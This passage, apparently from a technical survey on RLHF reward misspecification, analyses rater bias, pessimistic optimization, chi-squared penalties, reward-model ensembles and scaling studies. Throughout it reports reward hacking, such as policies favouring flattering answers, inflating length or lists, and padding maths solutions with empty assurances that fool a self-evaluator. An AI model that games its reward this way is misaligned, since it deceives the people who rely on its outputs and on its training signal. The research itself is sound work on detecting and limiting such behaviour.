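A reinforcement learning method that also tolerates corrupted data then finds a policy. With weaker coverage, they build a confidence set around the learned reward and choose a policy pessimistically. None of their three regret bounds contains a term that falls with n:

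| Coverage assumption | Growth of the floor with α | Reduction in α that halves the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | almost proportional to α | about 2-fold |
| Low relative condition number (much weaker) | α^(1/4) for small α | 16-fold |
| Bounded generalized coverage ratio | √α | 4-fold |

Trimming can worsen a bias that labelers share. Suppose A is better than B, but B wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons between them, and the developers trim the 10% of comparisons that the model fits worst (α = 10%). The fitted model favours B, so the comparisons it fits worst are those that A won. Trimming discards 100 of these 400 correct labels, and B's learned advantage rises from 0.405 to 0.69.

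The attacker in this model could have produced the tilt by rewriting a third of the A–B comparisons. If those make up 4% of the dataset, α is only 1.3%. Under uniform coverage, however, the floor is proportional to α/ξ, where ξ is small if the comparisons cover some feature poorly. Flattery varies in only 4% of the comparisons, so ξ is at most about 0.04 and α/ξ is at least about a third, before the other factors in the bound.

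All three approaches need correct labels to outnumber wrong ones on the comparisons that matter. On comparisons involving the flattering answer, most labels are wrong, so treating the minority labels as noise discounts the correct ones and preserves the error.

### How sensitive the reward is to a wrong model of the rater

Rater bias can also be described as an error in the assumed model of human choice. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how large an error in the inferred reward this causes. The paper studies rewards inferred from demonstrations instead of comparisons, and assumes that enough data would identify the reward if the human model were right.

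Hong and colleagues' negative result concerns tasks with continuous actions. For any assumed model and any dataset, they construct a human who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, but the squared error in the inferred reward parameters exceeds half of the largest squared distance possible. This human departs from the model only at the exact actions in the dataset. Because actions are continuous, that departure can involve very little probability and still produce this large an error. They consider such a human unlikely.

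The paper's positive result assumes that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, curving downwards at a rate of at least c. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most 2/c times the KL divergence between the human's real behaviour and the model's prediction. In tests with gridworlds and a lunar-landing game, some with real human demonstrations, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the reward. The paper also gives a simple navigation problem that violates the concavity assumption.

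The same argument works for a single comparison. Let d be B's reward minus A's. The average loss is lowest at d = 0.405. At the true value, d = −1, it is higher by the KL divergence between the raters' real choices (60% for B) and the predicted ones (27%), which is 0.240. Between these two points the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least 0.197, so

0.240 ≥ (0.197/2) · (error in d)².

The error is therefore at most 1.56, and it is actually 1.405. If raters chose B 30% of the time, the bound would be 0.16 and the error 0.15. Small biases cause small errors here, so improving the labelling should reduce the error. But for the flattering answer, the standard model of the rater is badly wrong, and the bound allows an error large enough to reverse the ranking.

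### A bound that ignores the source of the error

Another form of pessimism penalizes distance from the reference policy instead of using a confidence set. It can limit the damage from any error in the reward, including rater bias, which is the main reply to the claim that pessimism helps only with a shortage of data.

Let e = r̂ − r* now be the total error of the learned reward, and let ε be its root-mean-square size under the reference policy. The amount by which r̂ overstates a policy's reward is the average of e under π. Rewriting it as an average under π_ref and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

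average of e under π = average of (π/π_ref) · e under π_ref
≤ √(average of (π/π_ref)² under π_ref) · √(average of e² under π_ref)
= ε · √(1 + χ²).

The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under π_ref, though some papers define it as half this. 1 + χ², here called C, is the average density ratio used earlier to measure coverage. The derivation requires no assumptions about raters, sample size or model class, so the bound holds for any mixture of the three kinds of error.

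For best-of-N selection with no tied scores, the density ratio is N·u^(N−1), where u is uniform between 0 and 1. The mean of its square is N²/(2N − 1), so the overstatement is at most ε · N/√(2N − 1). With ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.15 for N = 4 and 0.71 for N = 100.

The bound is loose for random errors because it allows for the worst arrangement of errors. In the earlier example where independent noise had variance 2, the score of the best of 100 answers overstated its quality by 2.9, while the bound allows 10.

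A chi-squared penalty limits how much more common a policy can make rare answers far more strictly than a KL penalty does. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy that raised the share of extreme answers from one in a billion to 1% had a KL divergence of only 0.15 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

A variant uses the correlation between the proxy and true rewards. Rescale both so that they have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and let c be their correlation. Then the proxy minus c times the true reward has mean 0 and variance 1 − c², and the same inequality gives

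c · (true reward) ≥ (proxy reward) − √((1 − c²) · χ²),

where both rewards are averages under the optimized policy. In the three-answer example from the beginning, the correlation is 0.82. The bound then guarantees the following:

| β in the exponential tilt | Guaranteed change in true quality | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | at least +0.058 | +0.075 |
| 0.05 | at least +0.035 | +0.037 |
| 0.02 | at least −0.30 | −0.27 |

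The guarantee is close to the true value in every row, even though the error in this example is entirely systematic. Someone who knew the correlation and the spread of true quality could have stopped optimizing before the policy became worse than the reference.

### Penalizing the chi-squared divergence

The bound suggests choosing the policy that maximizes the learned reward minus (β/2) · C. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, analyse objectives of this kind. A short version of the argument has three steps:

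1. The learned reward understates π° by at most ε√C°, where C° is the coverage factor of π°.
2. The chosen policy π̂ has the highest penalized score. Its learned reward is therefore lower than that of π° by at most (β/2)(C° − Ĉ), where Ĉ is its own coverage factor.
3. The learned reward overstates π̂ by at most ε√Ĉ.

Adding these up gives

regret ≤ ε√C° + (β/2)C° + [ε√Ĉ − (β/2)Ĉ].

The bracket is at most ε²/(2β), because the penalty grows with Ĉ while the possible error grows only with √Ĉ. Setting β = ε/√C° makes the whole bound 2ε√C°. The bound no longer depends on the coverage of π̂, which restores the advantage of pessimism.

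The algorithm makes one small change to direct preference optimization, replacing the logarithm of π/π_ref with the sum of π/π_ref and its logarithm. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy class contains the right solution, the main theorem shows that regret falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Because n affects the bound only through the error term ε, the same argument works when raters are biased, except that ε stops shrinking as n grows.

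They illustrate the difference from a KL penalty with an example that has four possible answers. The reference policy gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half of the time. An excellent answer worth 1 and a worthless one each have probability 1/(2n), and another worthless answer has the remaining probability. In about 14% of large datasets, neither rare answer appears. The fit may then pick the wrong reward function, because the reward class contains two that differ only in which rare answer is excellent.

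With n = 10,000 and β = 0.05, the policy gives the rare worthless answer 69% of the time under a KL penalty, compared with about 0.05% under the combined penalty in Huang, Zhan and colleagues' algorithm. Raising β to 0.1 reduces the KL penalty's rate to 1.5%, but they use a more elaborate construction to extend the failure to every β.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the idea to selection among sampled answers. They take the reward model as given and describe it only by ε, its root-mean-square error on the given prompt. They prove that no method can guarantee a regret below about ε√C°/4 on every problem. Best-of-N can't always match this bound, because it misses good answers when N is too small and selects overrated ones when N is too large. Even at the best N, its regret can be of order ε^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 0.046 for ε = 0.01,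 compared with 0.01 for a method whose regret is of order ε.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples answers, computes a cutoff score, and accepts an answer with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. A slightly higher score therefore only slightly raises an answer's chance of being accepted. With a suitable β, the method matches the limit up to a constant. For any fixed β, drawing more samples cannot push its performance below the guaranteed level.

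The experiments compared best-of-N with the pessimistic method on mathematics and science questions with known answers, using four existing reward models. On grade-school problems with the smallest reward model, best-of-N with 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini lowered accuracy by 5.6%, whereas the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N did slightly better, with a gain of 13.1% against 12.4%.

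Across three sets of questions and four reward models, the pessimistic method had the higher average in 8 of 12 cases, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because Huang, Block and colleagues chose the best β for each case but kept N at 8,192. They did not separate the sources of the reward models' errors, and the method doesn't require this.

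### The price of the guarantee

The bound limits the harm from a wrong reward but does not correct the reward. With unlimited comparisons, ε converges to the root-mean-square size of the misspecification, so the bound never falls below 2ε√C°.

The protection also depends on the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives the flattering answer B 2% of the time and the correct answer A otherwise, and the learned reward favours B by 0.405. With a chi-squared penalty and β = 0.2, the optimized policy gives B 6% of the time, however many comparisons raters make. If the reference policy already gives B half of the time, the optimized policy always gives B. In the first case, B would also stay at 6% if it were truly the better answer, because the penalty doesn't depend on why an answer is rare.

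Developers need a value of ε to choose β, but they can't estimate it from the comparisons if the raters are biased. Held-out comparisons measure how closely the reward model matches the raters' choices, so a model that has learned their bias perfectly appears to have almost no error. If a developer set β from that estimate, the penalty would shrink to zero as the data grew, and the policy would end up giving B every time. To prevent this, developers need an independent check on at least some answers, such as the known solutions in the mathematics tests.

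## What disagreement between reward models can reveal

In practice, pessimistic methods use rougher estimates of uncertainty in place of the confidence set. The most common method, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), is to train several reward models and treat differences between their scores as a sign of error. Disagreement can reveal errors that the models make independently, but not errors that they all make, which include most rater bias and some errors that more comparisons would correct.

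### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores of an ensemble. One takes the mean, and another takes the minimum. The third penalizes disagreement:

mean of the scores − λ · (variance of the scores).

Suppose five models score three answers, and λ is 0.5:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalized mean |
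|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Off-topic | 6.0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.0, 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Flattering | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The mean picks the off-topic answer over the sound one because a single model badly overrates it. The minimum and the penalized mean pick the sound one. If the flattering answer is also available, all three rules pick it because the models agree on its high score.

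Taking the minimum of the models' scores only makes sense if the models have a common zero point. Training on comparisons doesn't set one, so one model might score every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the others, and the minimum would always be that model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair.

### Gains with a simulated rater

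Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels at random. Each ensemble had five reward models, with 44 million parameters each in the main experiments. All five started from the same pretrained network and trained on the same comparisons, and differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data.

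Best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 answers showed no overoptimization when it used the ensemble's minimum score or penalized mean. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with flipped labels (the abstract gives 70%). The plain mean also beat a single model, but it overoptimized when labels were noisy.

Under reinforcement learning, optimizing the ensemble's minimum reward or its variance-penalized mean reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering quality. With a single reward model, preventing it took a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably. With flipped labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized their mean, but only by about 20% under the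 variance penalty. This suggests the policy maximizing the mean had been exploiting errors of individual members.

The set-up favours ensembles, because it has no rater bias and the label errors are random.

### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons of assistant answers, on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, and on a third task that scored whether a summary was factually consistent with its source. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times. A pretrain ensemble combines five reward models from different pretraining runs, while a fine-tune ensemble combines five from the same pretraining run.

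Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to make the same mistakes. When one model picked the answer it rated highest out of N, the others from its run also scored that answer too high, while models from other runs scored it much lower. Given the same 16 answers, two models from different runs picked different ones more than half the time.

Pretrain ensembles worked better as a result. With the largest reward models, the selected summaries beat those of the unoptimized policy 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for a fine-tune ensemble and 90% for a pretrain ensemble. A still larger reward model, trained on the same comparisons, judged the summaries. Ensembles also did better when the judge was a separate language model not trained on these comparisons, but this evaluation showed more reward hacking under reinforcement learning. The larger reward model may therefore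 have shared some of the ensembles' errors.

Some exploits worked on every member of the pretrain ensembles:

- Assistant answers turned into lists. About 8% of the answers in the comparison data had this format, against roughly half after reinforcement learning.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, and the longest sequence they had in common with the source text doubled too.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers.

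Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to understate uncertainty far from their training data, where the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

### Pessimism with a single reward model

An ensemble of five costs about five times as much to run as one model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune a single reward model to minimize

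(average score of best-of-n answers − average score of the reference policy's answers) + β · (loss on the comparisons).

In each round, the current reward model selects the best of n answers, and training lowers the scores of those answers relative to typical ones. The loss term limits this by penalizing scores that fit the comparisons badly, so a high score tends to remain only if the comparisons support it.

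They tested the method on Reddit summaries with 1-billion-parameter models and a language-model judge. Best-of-64 selection beat human summaries 39.2% of the time with the pessimistic reward model and 32.0% with the original. Under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the figures were 40.8% and 7.2%. But the original reward model reached 40.2% with an ordinary KL penalty, so on this task pessimism mostly substituted for the penalty. Pessimism had a larger advantage over the KL penalty in a test that rewarded positive film reviews, where it scored 98.3% and the penalty 91.8%.

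This method's guarantee, like the earlier ones for pessimism, assumes unbiased raters. If raters usually choose a flattering answer, the loss term will keep that answer's score high.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize unfamiliar answers instead. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on typical answers, then subtract the network's error on a new answer from that answer's reward score. On grade-school mathematics with 512 samples per problem, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%, but choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward score gave 80.3%. On a set of reasoning problems from other domains, accuracy was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with the combination and 22.1% with familiarity alone. Most of the gain therefore came from avoiding unusual answers, and outside the original domain, adding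 the reward score lowered accuracy.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) train several subnetworks within one reward model and then merge them. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the better versions of the merged model generally kept gold scores higher than four-member ensembles did, whichever of Coste and colleagues' three rules the ensembles used. Fu and Xue trained their gold model on the same preference data as the other reward models, so this test could miss errors that come from the data.

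### The part of the error that averaging leaves

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much an ensemble can help when its members' errors are correlated. Suppose J models each have an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the average error:

Var = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

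This equals σ² divided by the effective size of the ensemble, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), which is the number of independent models that would do equally well. The formula comes from survey statistics, as Afrin and Shihab note. Their contribution is to connect it with selection: if the errors are normally distributed, the best-scoring of K answers has an expected overstatement of at most √(2 · Var · log K), leaving aside any constant error for the prompt. With ρ = 0.5, σ = 1 and K = 100, this gives:

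| Models | Effective size | Variance of average error | Limit on overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.03 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.625 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.505 | 2.16 |

Adding more models cannot raise the effective size above 1/ρ, which is 2 here. If the errors of the 100 models were independent, the limit would be only 0.30.

The models' errors can be positively correlated because each error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u. Averaging the scores of J models leaves c unchanged and shrinks u, so the error of the average has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J. Disagreement, the mean squared distance of the scores from their average, has an expected value of Var(u) · (J − 1)/J, which doesn't depend on c.

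Suppose two ensembles of four reward models both have Var(u) = 1, but Var(c) is 0 in the first and 4 in the second. The average disagreement is 0.75 in both, although the variance of the average error is 0.25 in the first and 4.25 in the second. A variance penalty would therefore treat the two ensembles alike.

### Why the scores can't identify shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no other calculation on the scores can recover the shared part either. Let q be an answer's true quality and e the error of one model. Take any function h of the answer that averages zero over the candidates. If true quality were q + h and every model's error were e − h, each score would be

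(q + h) + (e − h) = q + e,

which is exactly what it was before. The same scores are therefore compatible with any shared error of this kind.

In the earlier flattery example, suppose a thousand reward models all score the flattering answer B 0.405 above the correct answer A. If B really is better by 0.405, the models are right. If A is better by 1, every model overrates B relative to A by 1.405. The scores are the same in both cases, and so are their minimum, mean and variance.

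Identifying shared error therefore requires outside information or a further assumption. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) assumes that a function of uncertainty bounds the size of the misspecification, and measures uncertainty by disagreement between value estimates and between human annotators. An error shared by all the estimates and annotators would not produce disagreement, so it would violate any bound that is small when they agree.

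An experiment by Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, shows both the problem and the use of outside information. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it when an evaluator model judged its answer correct. When the model evaluated its own answers, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

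Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the model's own judgements with those of three frozen models from other developers. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the model found patterns that most of the four evaluators accepted. They did not test using the minimum of the judgements or penalizing their variance. Showing the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the training problems largely prevented the collapse, and with 10%, accuracy remained stable.

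### Measurements of shared error

Measuring the error that reward models share requires a separate measure of quality, which has its own errors. If a held-out judge model stands in for true quality, its mistakes enter every reward model's measured error and look exactly like shared error. Suppose four reward models have independent errors with variance 1, and the judge's errors are also independent with variance 1. The measured errors would have a correlation of 0.5, and the four models would appear to have an effective size of 1.6 instead of 4. Afrin and Shihab show that using two judges with independent errors would remove this distortion.

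Their audit of existing reward models used a single held-out judge. Ensembles of four, drawn from three model families, had effective sizes of 1.56 and 1.49 on answers from two small language models, which correspond to a correlation slightly above 0.5. The judge's own errors may have made these effective sizes too low. Going from one reward model to four reduced the overstatement of the best of 32 answers from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss of quality compared with the best available answer shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. Each row of the audit tested only one combination of reward models, so we can't tell from it whether mixing families helps.

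Finding two suitable judges is difficult. The scores of two held-out judges from different families correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Kohli (2026), whom Afrin and Shihab cite, found that nine leading judge models from seven families were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

A second audit used mathematics problems with known answers, so it didn't need the judge. Selecting with five reward models instead of one raised the share of correct answers by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Selecting by the minimum or by the uncertainty-penalized score gave a correct answer for 13 of 120 problems, compared with 12 for the plain mean. Only 3% of the language model's attempts were correct, so the audit could have missed moderate differences between the selection rules.

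Afrin and Shihab also derive a certificate, an upper limit on the selected answer's error that holds with a stated probability. On real data it was valid but uninformative, because every limit equaled the largest error the scoring scale permits. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the median estimated error variance was 0.017. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful certificate would need about 100,000 pairs.

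### Shared error and misspecification

It is tempting to treat disagreement as estimation error and shared error as misspecification, but whether an error is shared also depends on how developers build the ensemble:

| Source of error | When members disagree | When members agree |
|---|---|---|
| Too few comparisons | They learn from different samples | They learn from the same sample |
| Uncovered answers | They extrapolate differently | Common pretraining leads to the same extrapolation |
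| Narrow model class | Their architectures fail in different ways | They have the same architecture |
| Rater bias | Their raters have different biases | Their raters have the same bias |

Chance error in a small dataset can affect every member of an ensemble. Suppose a flattering answer wins 11 of its 20 comparisons with a careful answer by chance, although raters usually prefer the careful one. If five reward models all fit these comparisons well, all five will favour the flattering answer. Training each member on a random resample would expose the uncertainty, since the careful answer would win a majority in about a quarter of resamples. Coste and colleagues instead gave every member the full dataset, because training on less data made the individual models worse.

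The toy example with quality and length shows how pretraining can affect scores for answers that the training comparisons don't cover. Three reward models with different inductive biases scored the padded answer 1.9, 5.5 and 9.1, and all three scored the thorough answer 3. Choosing the answer with the highest minimum score would therefore select the thorough one. If shared pretraining gave all three models the strongest bias towards length, they would all score the padded answer 9.1, and the same rule would select it. Training on comparisons that include padded answers would nearly remove this error, even though all the models share it.

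Separate training doesn't guarantee different errors. In experiments on robot dynamics models, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) replaced five output heads on one network with five independent networks, which improved the ratio of error to spread by a factor of 2.0. The independent networks also had 3.5 times as many parameters, which may explain some of the gain. Even with independent networks, the spread between them cannot measure a flaw they all share.

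The exploits that Eisenstein and colleagues found probably have different sources. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the raters showed no overall preference for them, and the reward models' high scores for lists look more like shared extrapolation. Raters did slightly prefer longer summaries and summaries with more copied text, and optimization increased both traits far beyond the range in the data. Adding comparisons with many list-heavy answers might correct the error about lists, but adding comparisons with longer or more heavily copied summaries might partly confirm what the raters already prefer.

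## What more comparisons and larger reward models repair

Researchers need the true reward of thousands of answers to see when optimization starts to damage quality. People are too slow and expensive to supply it, so most experiments use a gold reward model instead. The gold model labels the comparisons, smaller proxy models learn from those labels, and the gold model then scores the answers the proxies select. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies used synthetic set-ups like this, and its own "non-synthetic" test used GPT-4o in place of people.

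### What gold-model experiments can measure

The rater-bias term of the identity is zero because the gold model also defines the true reward. Gao and colleagues used labels that never vary, so the best Bradley–Terry fit makes the score gaps as large as it can, and they rescaled the proxies' scores afterwards. But the ranking is still correct, and best-of-N selection depends only on the ranking.

By contrast, experimenters introduce model-class error on purpose. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that human judgement is generally too complex for the reward model to represent, and treats a small proxy imitating a large gold model as a small-scale version of that problem. Wolf and colleagues also cite the difference in size to justify using a gold model. But the experimenter chooses that difference, and nobody knows what size ratio would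 match real raters. These experiments can therefore show how model-class error behaves, but not how much of it a commercial reward model has.

### Proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as gold. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, of which they held out 10% for validation. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the main policy had 1.2 billion. With d = √KL, the gold reward, measured from its starting value, followed

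best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. Under best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) with a gain of α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at four times the peak's KL under best-of-N, and at about 7.4 times the peak's KL under reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

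In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, larger proxy reward models had a smaller β. If β halves and α stays the same, the best-of-N peak is twice as high and occurs at four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every proxy size, so a larger proxy mostly weakened the downturn. This fits the paper's view that unfamiliar answers cause the downturn. The paper attributes the shortfall in α to independent noise.

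More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but α and β followed no clean trend in the amount of data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. (Gao and colleagues mention that this threshold contradicts some of their other internal findings, so it may be specific to the set-up.)

A small dataset also means fewer training steps, which could explain the poor results by itself. They tested this by training on 2,000 comparisons four times over:

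| Training data | Validation loss | Improvement on chance (0.693) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 0.038 |

The extra passes didn't change the gold reward after optimization, whereas 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially, so the proxies had lacked information. Because the labels contained no random errors, this estimation error came from having seen too few cases.

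### A law for the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues looked for the missing trend in data. They claim that the best attainable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the furthest that the policy may move from the reference policy.

Their theory treats answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. The upper bound has two halves:

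1. Suppose the policy stays within K of a reference policy that ignores reward. An inequality for relative entropy limits its gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The best choice, t = √(2K)/σ, gives σ√(2K). This half holds even for someone who knows every reward exactly.
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The best of n normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log n), so the gain is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

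The second half does not depend on label noise. The limit would apply even if the comparisons revealed the exact reward of every answer in them, because the only way to find a better answer is to examine more answers. Comparing every pair among √(2M) answers and picking the best relevant one comes within a factor of √2 of the bound when K and M are large.

The theory also suggests setting K near log(pM). The KL of best-of-N is close to log N − 1, so the number of answers worth selecting from grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons.

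The independence assumption is strong because real reward models generalize. A model that has learned to penalize fabricated citations can mark down one it has never seen. In the experiments, the proxies score new answers to new prompts, and the comparisons would be useless for that if answers were independent. The theorem therefore motivates the formula but doesn't prove that it holds for real reward models.

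### From 600 to 300,000 comparisons

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers from a 4-billion-parameter language model. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000. They tested the proxies on 128 other prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest gold reward that any amount of optimization achieved. (A developer without a gold model wouldn't know where to stop, so would often get less.)

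They fitted a + b·f(M) to ten models in each setting. With the exponential tilt as the optimizer, the share of variance explained (R²) included:

| Proxy and labels | f = √(log M) | f = log M | f = √M | f = M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B, noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B, exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

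Best-of-N gave similar results. Growth proportional to M or √M is clearly wrong, but √(log M) fits only slightly better than log M. A paired test favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with exact labels and found no significant difference for the smallest.

For the noisy runs, Aouad and colleagues drew each label from the Bradley–Terry model, using the gold scores. This changed 33.6% of the labels but introduced no rater bias, because the rater reward in these runs equals the gold reward. The same slow growth appeared, with slightly looser fits. The researchers suggest that the noise needs more comparisons to average out.

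From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, M grows 500-fold, but √(log M) grows only from 2.53 to 3.55, a factor of 1.4. The measured gains needn't grow by that same factor, because the fitted curve has a free intercept a. But the intercept doesn't affect how the increases compare with one another:

| Comparisons | √(log M) | Increase since M = 600, relative to the increase up to M = 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
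| 6,000 | 2.95 | 41% |
| 60,000 | 3.32 | 77% |
| 300,000 | 3.55 | 100% |
| 3 million | 3.86 | 130% |
| 150 million | 4.34 | 177% |

The last two rows are extrapolations. If the curve holds that far, a second 500-fold increase in comparisons would add about three quarters as much as the first, and doubling √(log M) from its value at 300,000 comparisons would take about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons. A developer with a large dataset can therefore expect little from doubling it, even if the raters never make a mistake.

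This applies to more data of the same kind. Comparisons of the optimized policy's own answers can help much more, as the experiments with iterated RLHF showed. Gao and colleagues' formula also implies a gain from splitting a reinforcement learning run of total distance d into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model. The split adds βd·log k to the gold reward if α and β stay fixed and distances add up across rounds.

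### Slow estimation or limited capacity

The slow growth doesn't show that only estimation error remains. Aouad and colleagues compared four formulas that all grow without limit, but a curve with a ceiling could fit about as well, and that ceiling could reflect model-class error. For example, a − b/M^0.1 can match a √(log M) curve over this range with an R² of about 0.998. By M = 300,000, the curve with the ceiling would have covered only 46% of the distance from its starting value to its ceiling. Ten points are too few to distinguish the two curves.

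The curve is also harder to interpret because proxies with more data received more weight updates. Each made a single pass through its data in batches of 600, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest 500. Gao and colleagues' control suggests that extra passes matter little, but they didn't test anything as extreme as a single update. M also grew with the number of prompts, so the curve can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

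Increasing the size of the proxy can reduce model-class error, because a larger network can express more functions, but it usually also reduces estimation error, because a larger pretrained network tends to learn more from each comparison. The two effects can be separated only by adding data. As the data grow, an advantage due to faster learning should shrink, while one due to capacity should remain.

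The evidence is mixed on whether more comparisons erase the advantage of larger reward models. Past the 2,000-comparison threshold, Gao and colleagues' larger proxies generally improved faster than the smaller ones. However, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) found that models of different sizes converged in accuracy as its preference dataset grew. A proxy as large as the gold model would nearly eliminate model-class error, but neither scaling study trained one. The largest proxy had 3 billion parameters to the gold model's 6 billion in one study, and 4 billion to 70 billion in the other.

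*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) varied the size of judges that state in words which of two creative stories is better. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge labelled the training data for judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For judges that gave only a verdict, each doubling in size was associated with about 136 more Elo points for the trained policy, equivalent to winning 69% of comparisons against a policy trained with a judge half the size. The gains continued even when the judge was larger than the policy. All judges learned from the same pool of about 21,800 labelled pairs, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of capacity from that of faster learning either.

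Their results also count against a hypothesis for which Gao and colleagues found weak support, that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often at every size, but produced worse policies in seven of eight matched settings. They were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. In a separate test, training against a judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than training against a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

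### Experiments with real human labels

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split real human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimized policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model scored the policies lower than the first did. Larger reward models were more robust.

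Both halves of the data came from the same raters, so a divergence between models of the same size can't come from rater bias or model-class error. It is therefore direct evidence that policies exploit estimation error. The divergence probably understates the total damage because, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, the two models may share failures.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared simulated labels with labels from 16 crowdworkers. When crowdworkers both labelled the training data and judged the results, the win rate rose and then fell as optimization increased. Rater bias can't explain this overoptimization, because the same group's preferences defined success. Simulated annotators with added variability reproduced the pattern, but a single, much more consistent GPT-4 annotator produced no overoptimization.

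The paper attributes the effect to inconsistent labels degrading the reward model. If that is right, part of the effect is estimation error. But Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization with perfectly consistent labels, so inconsistency isn't necessary for it.

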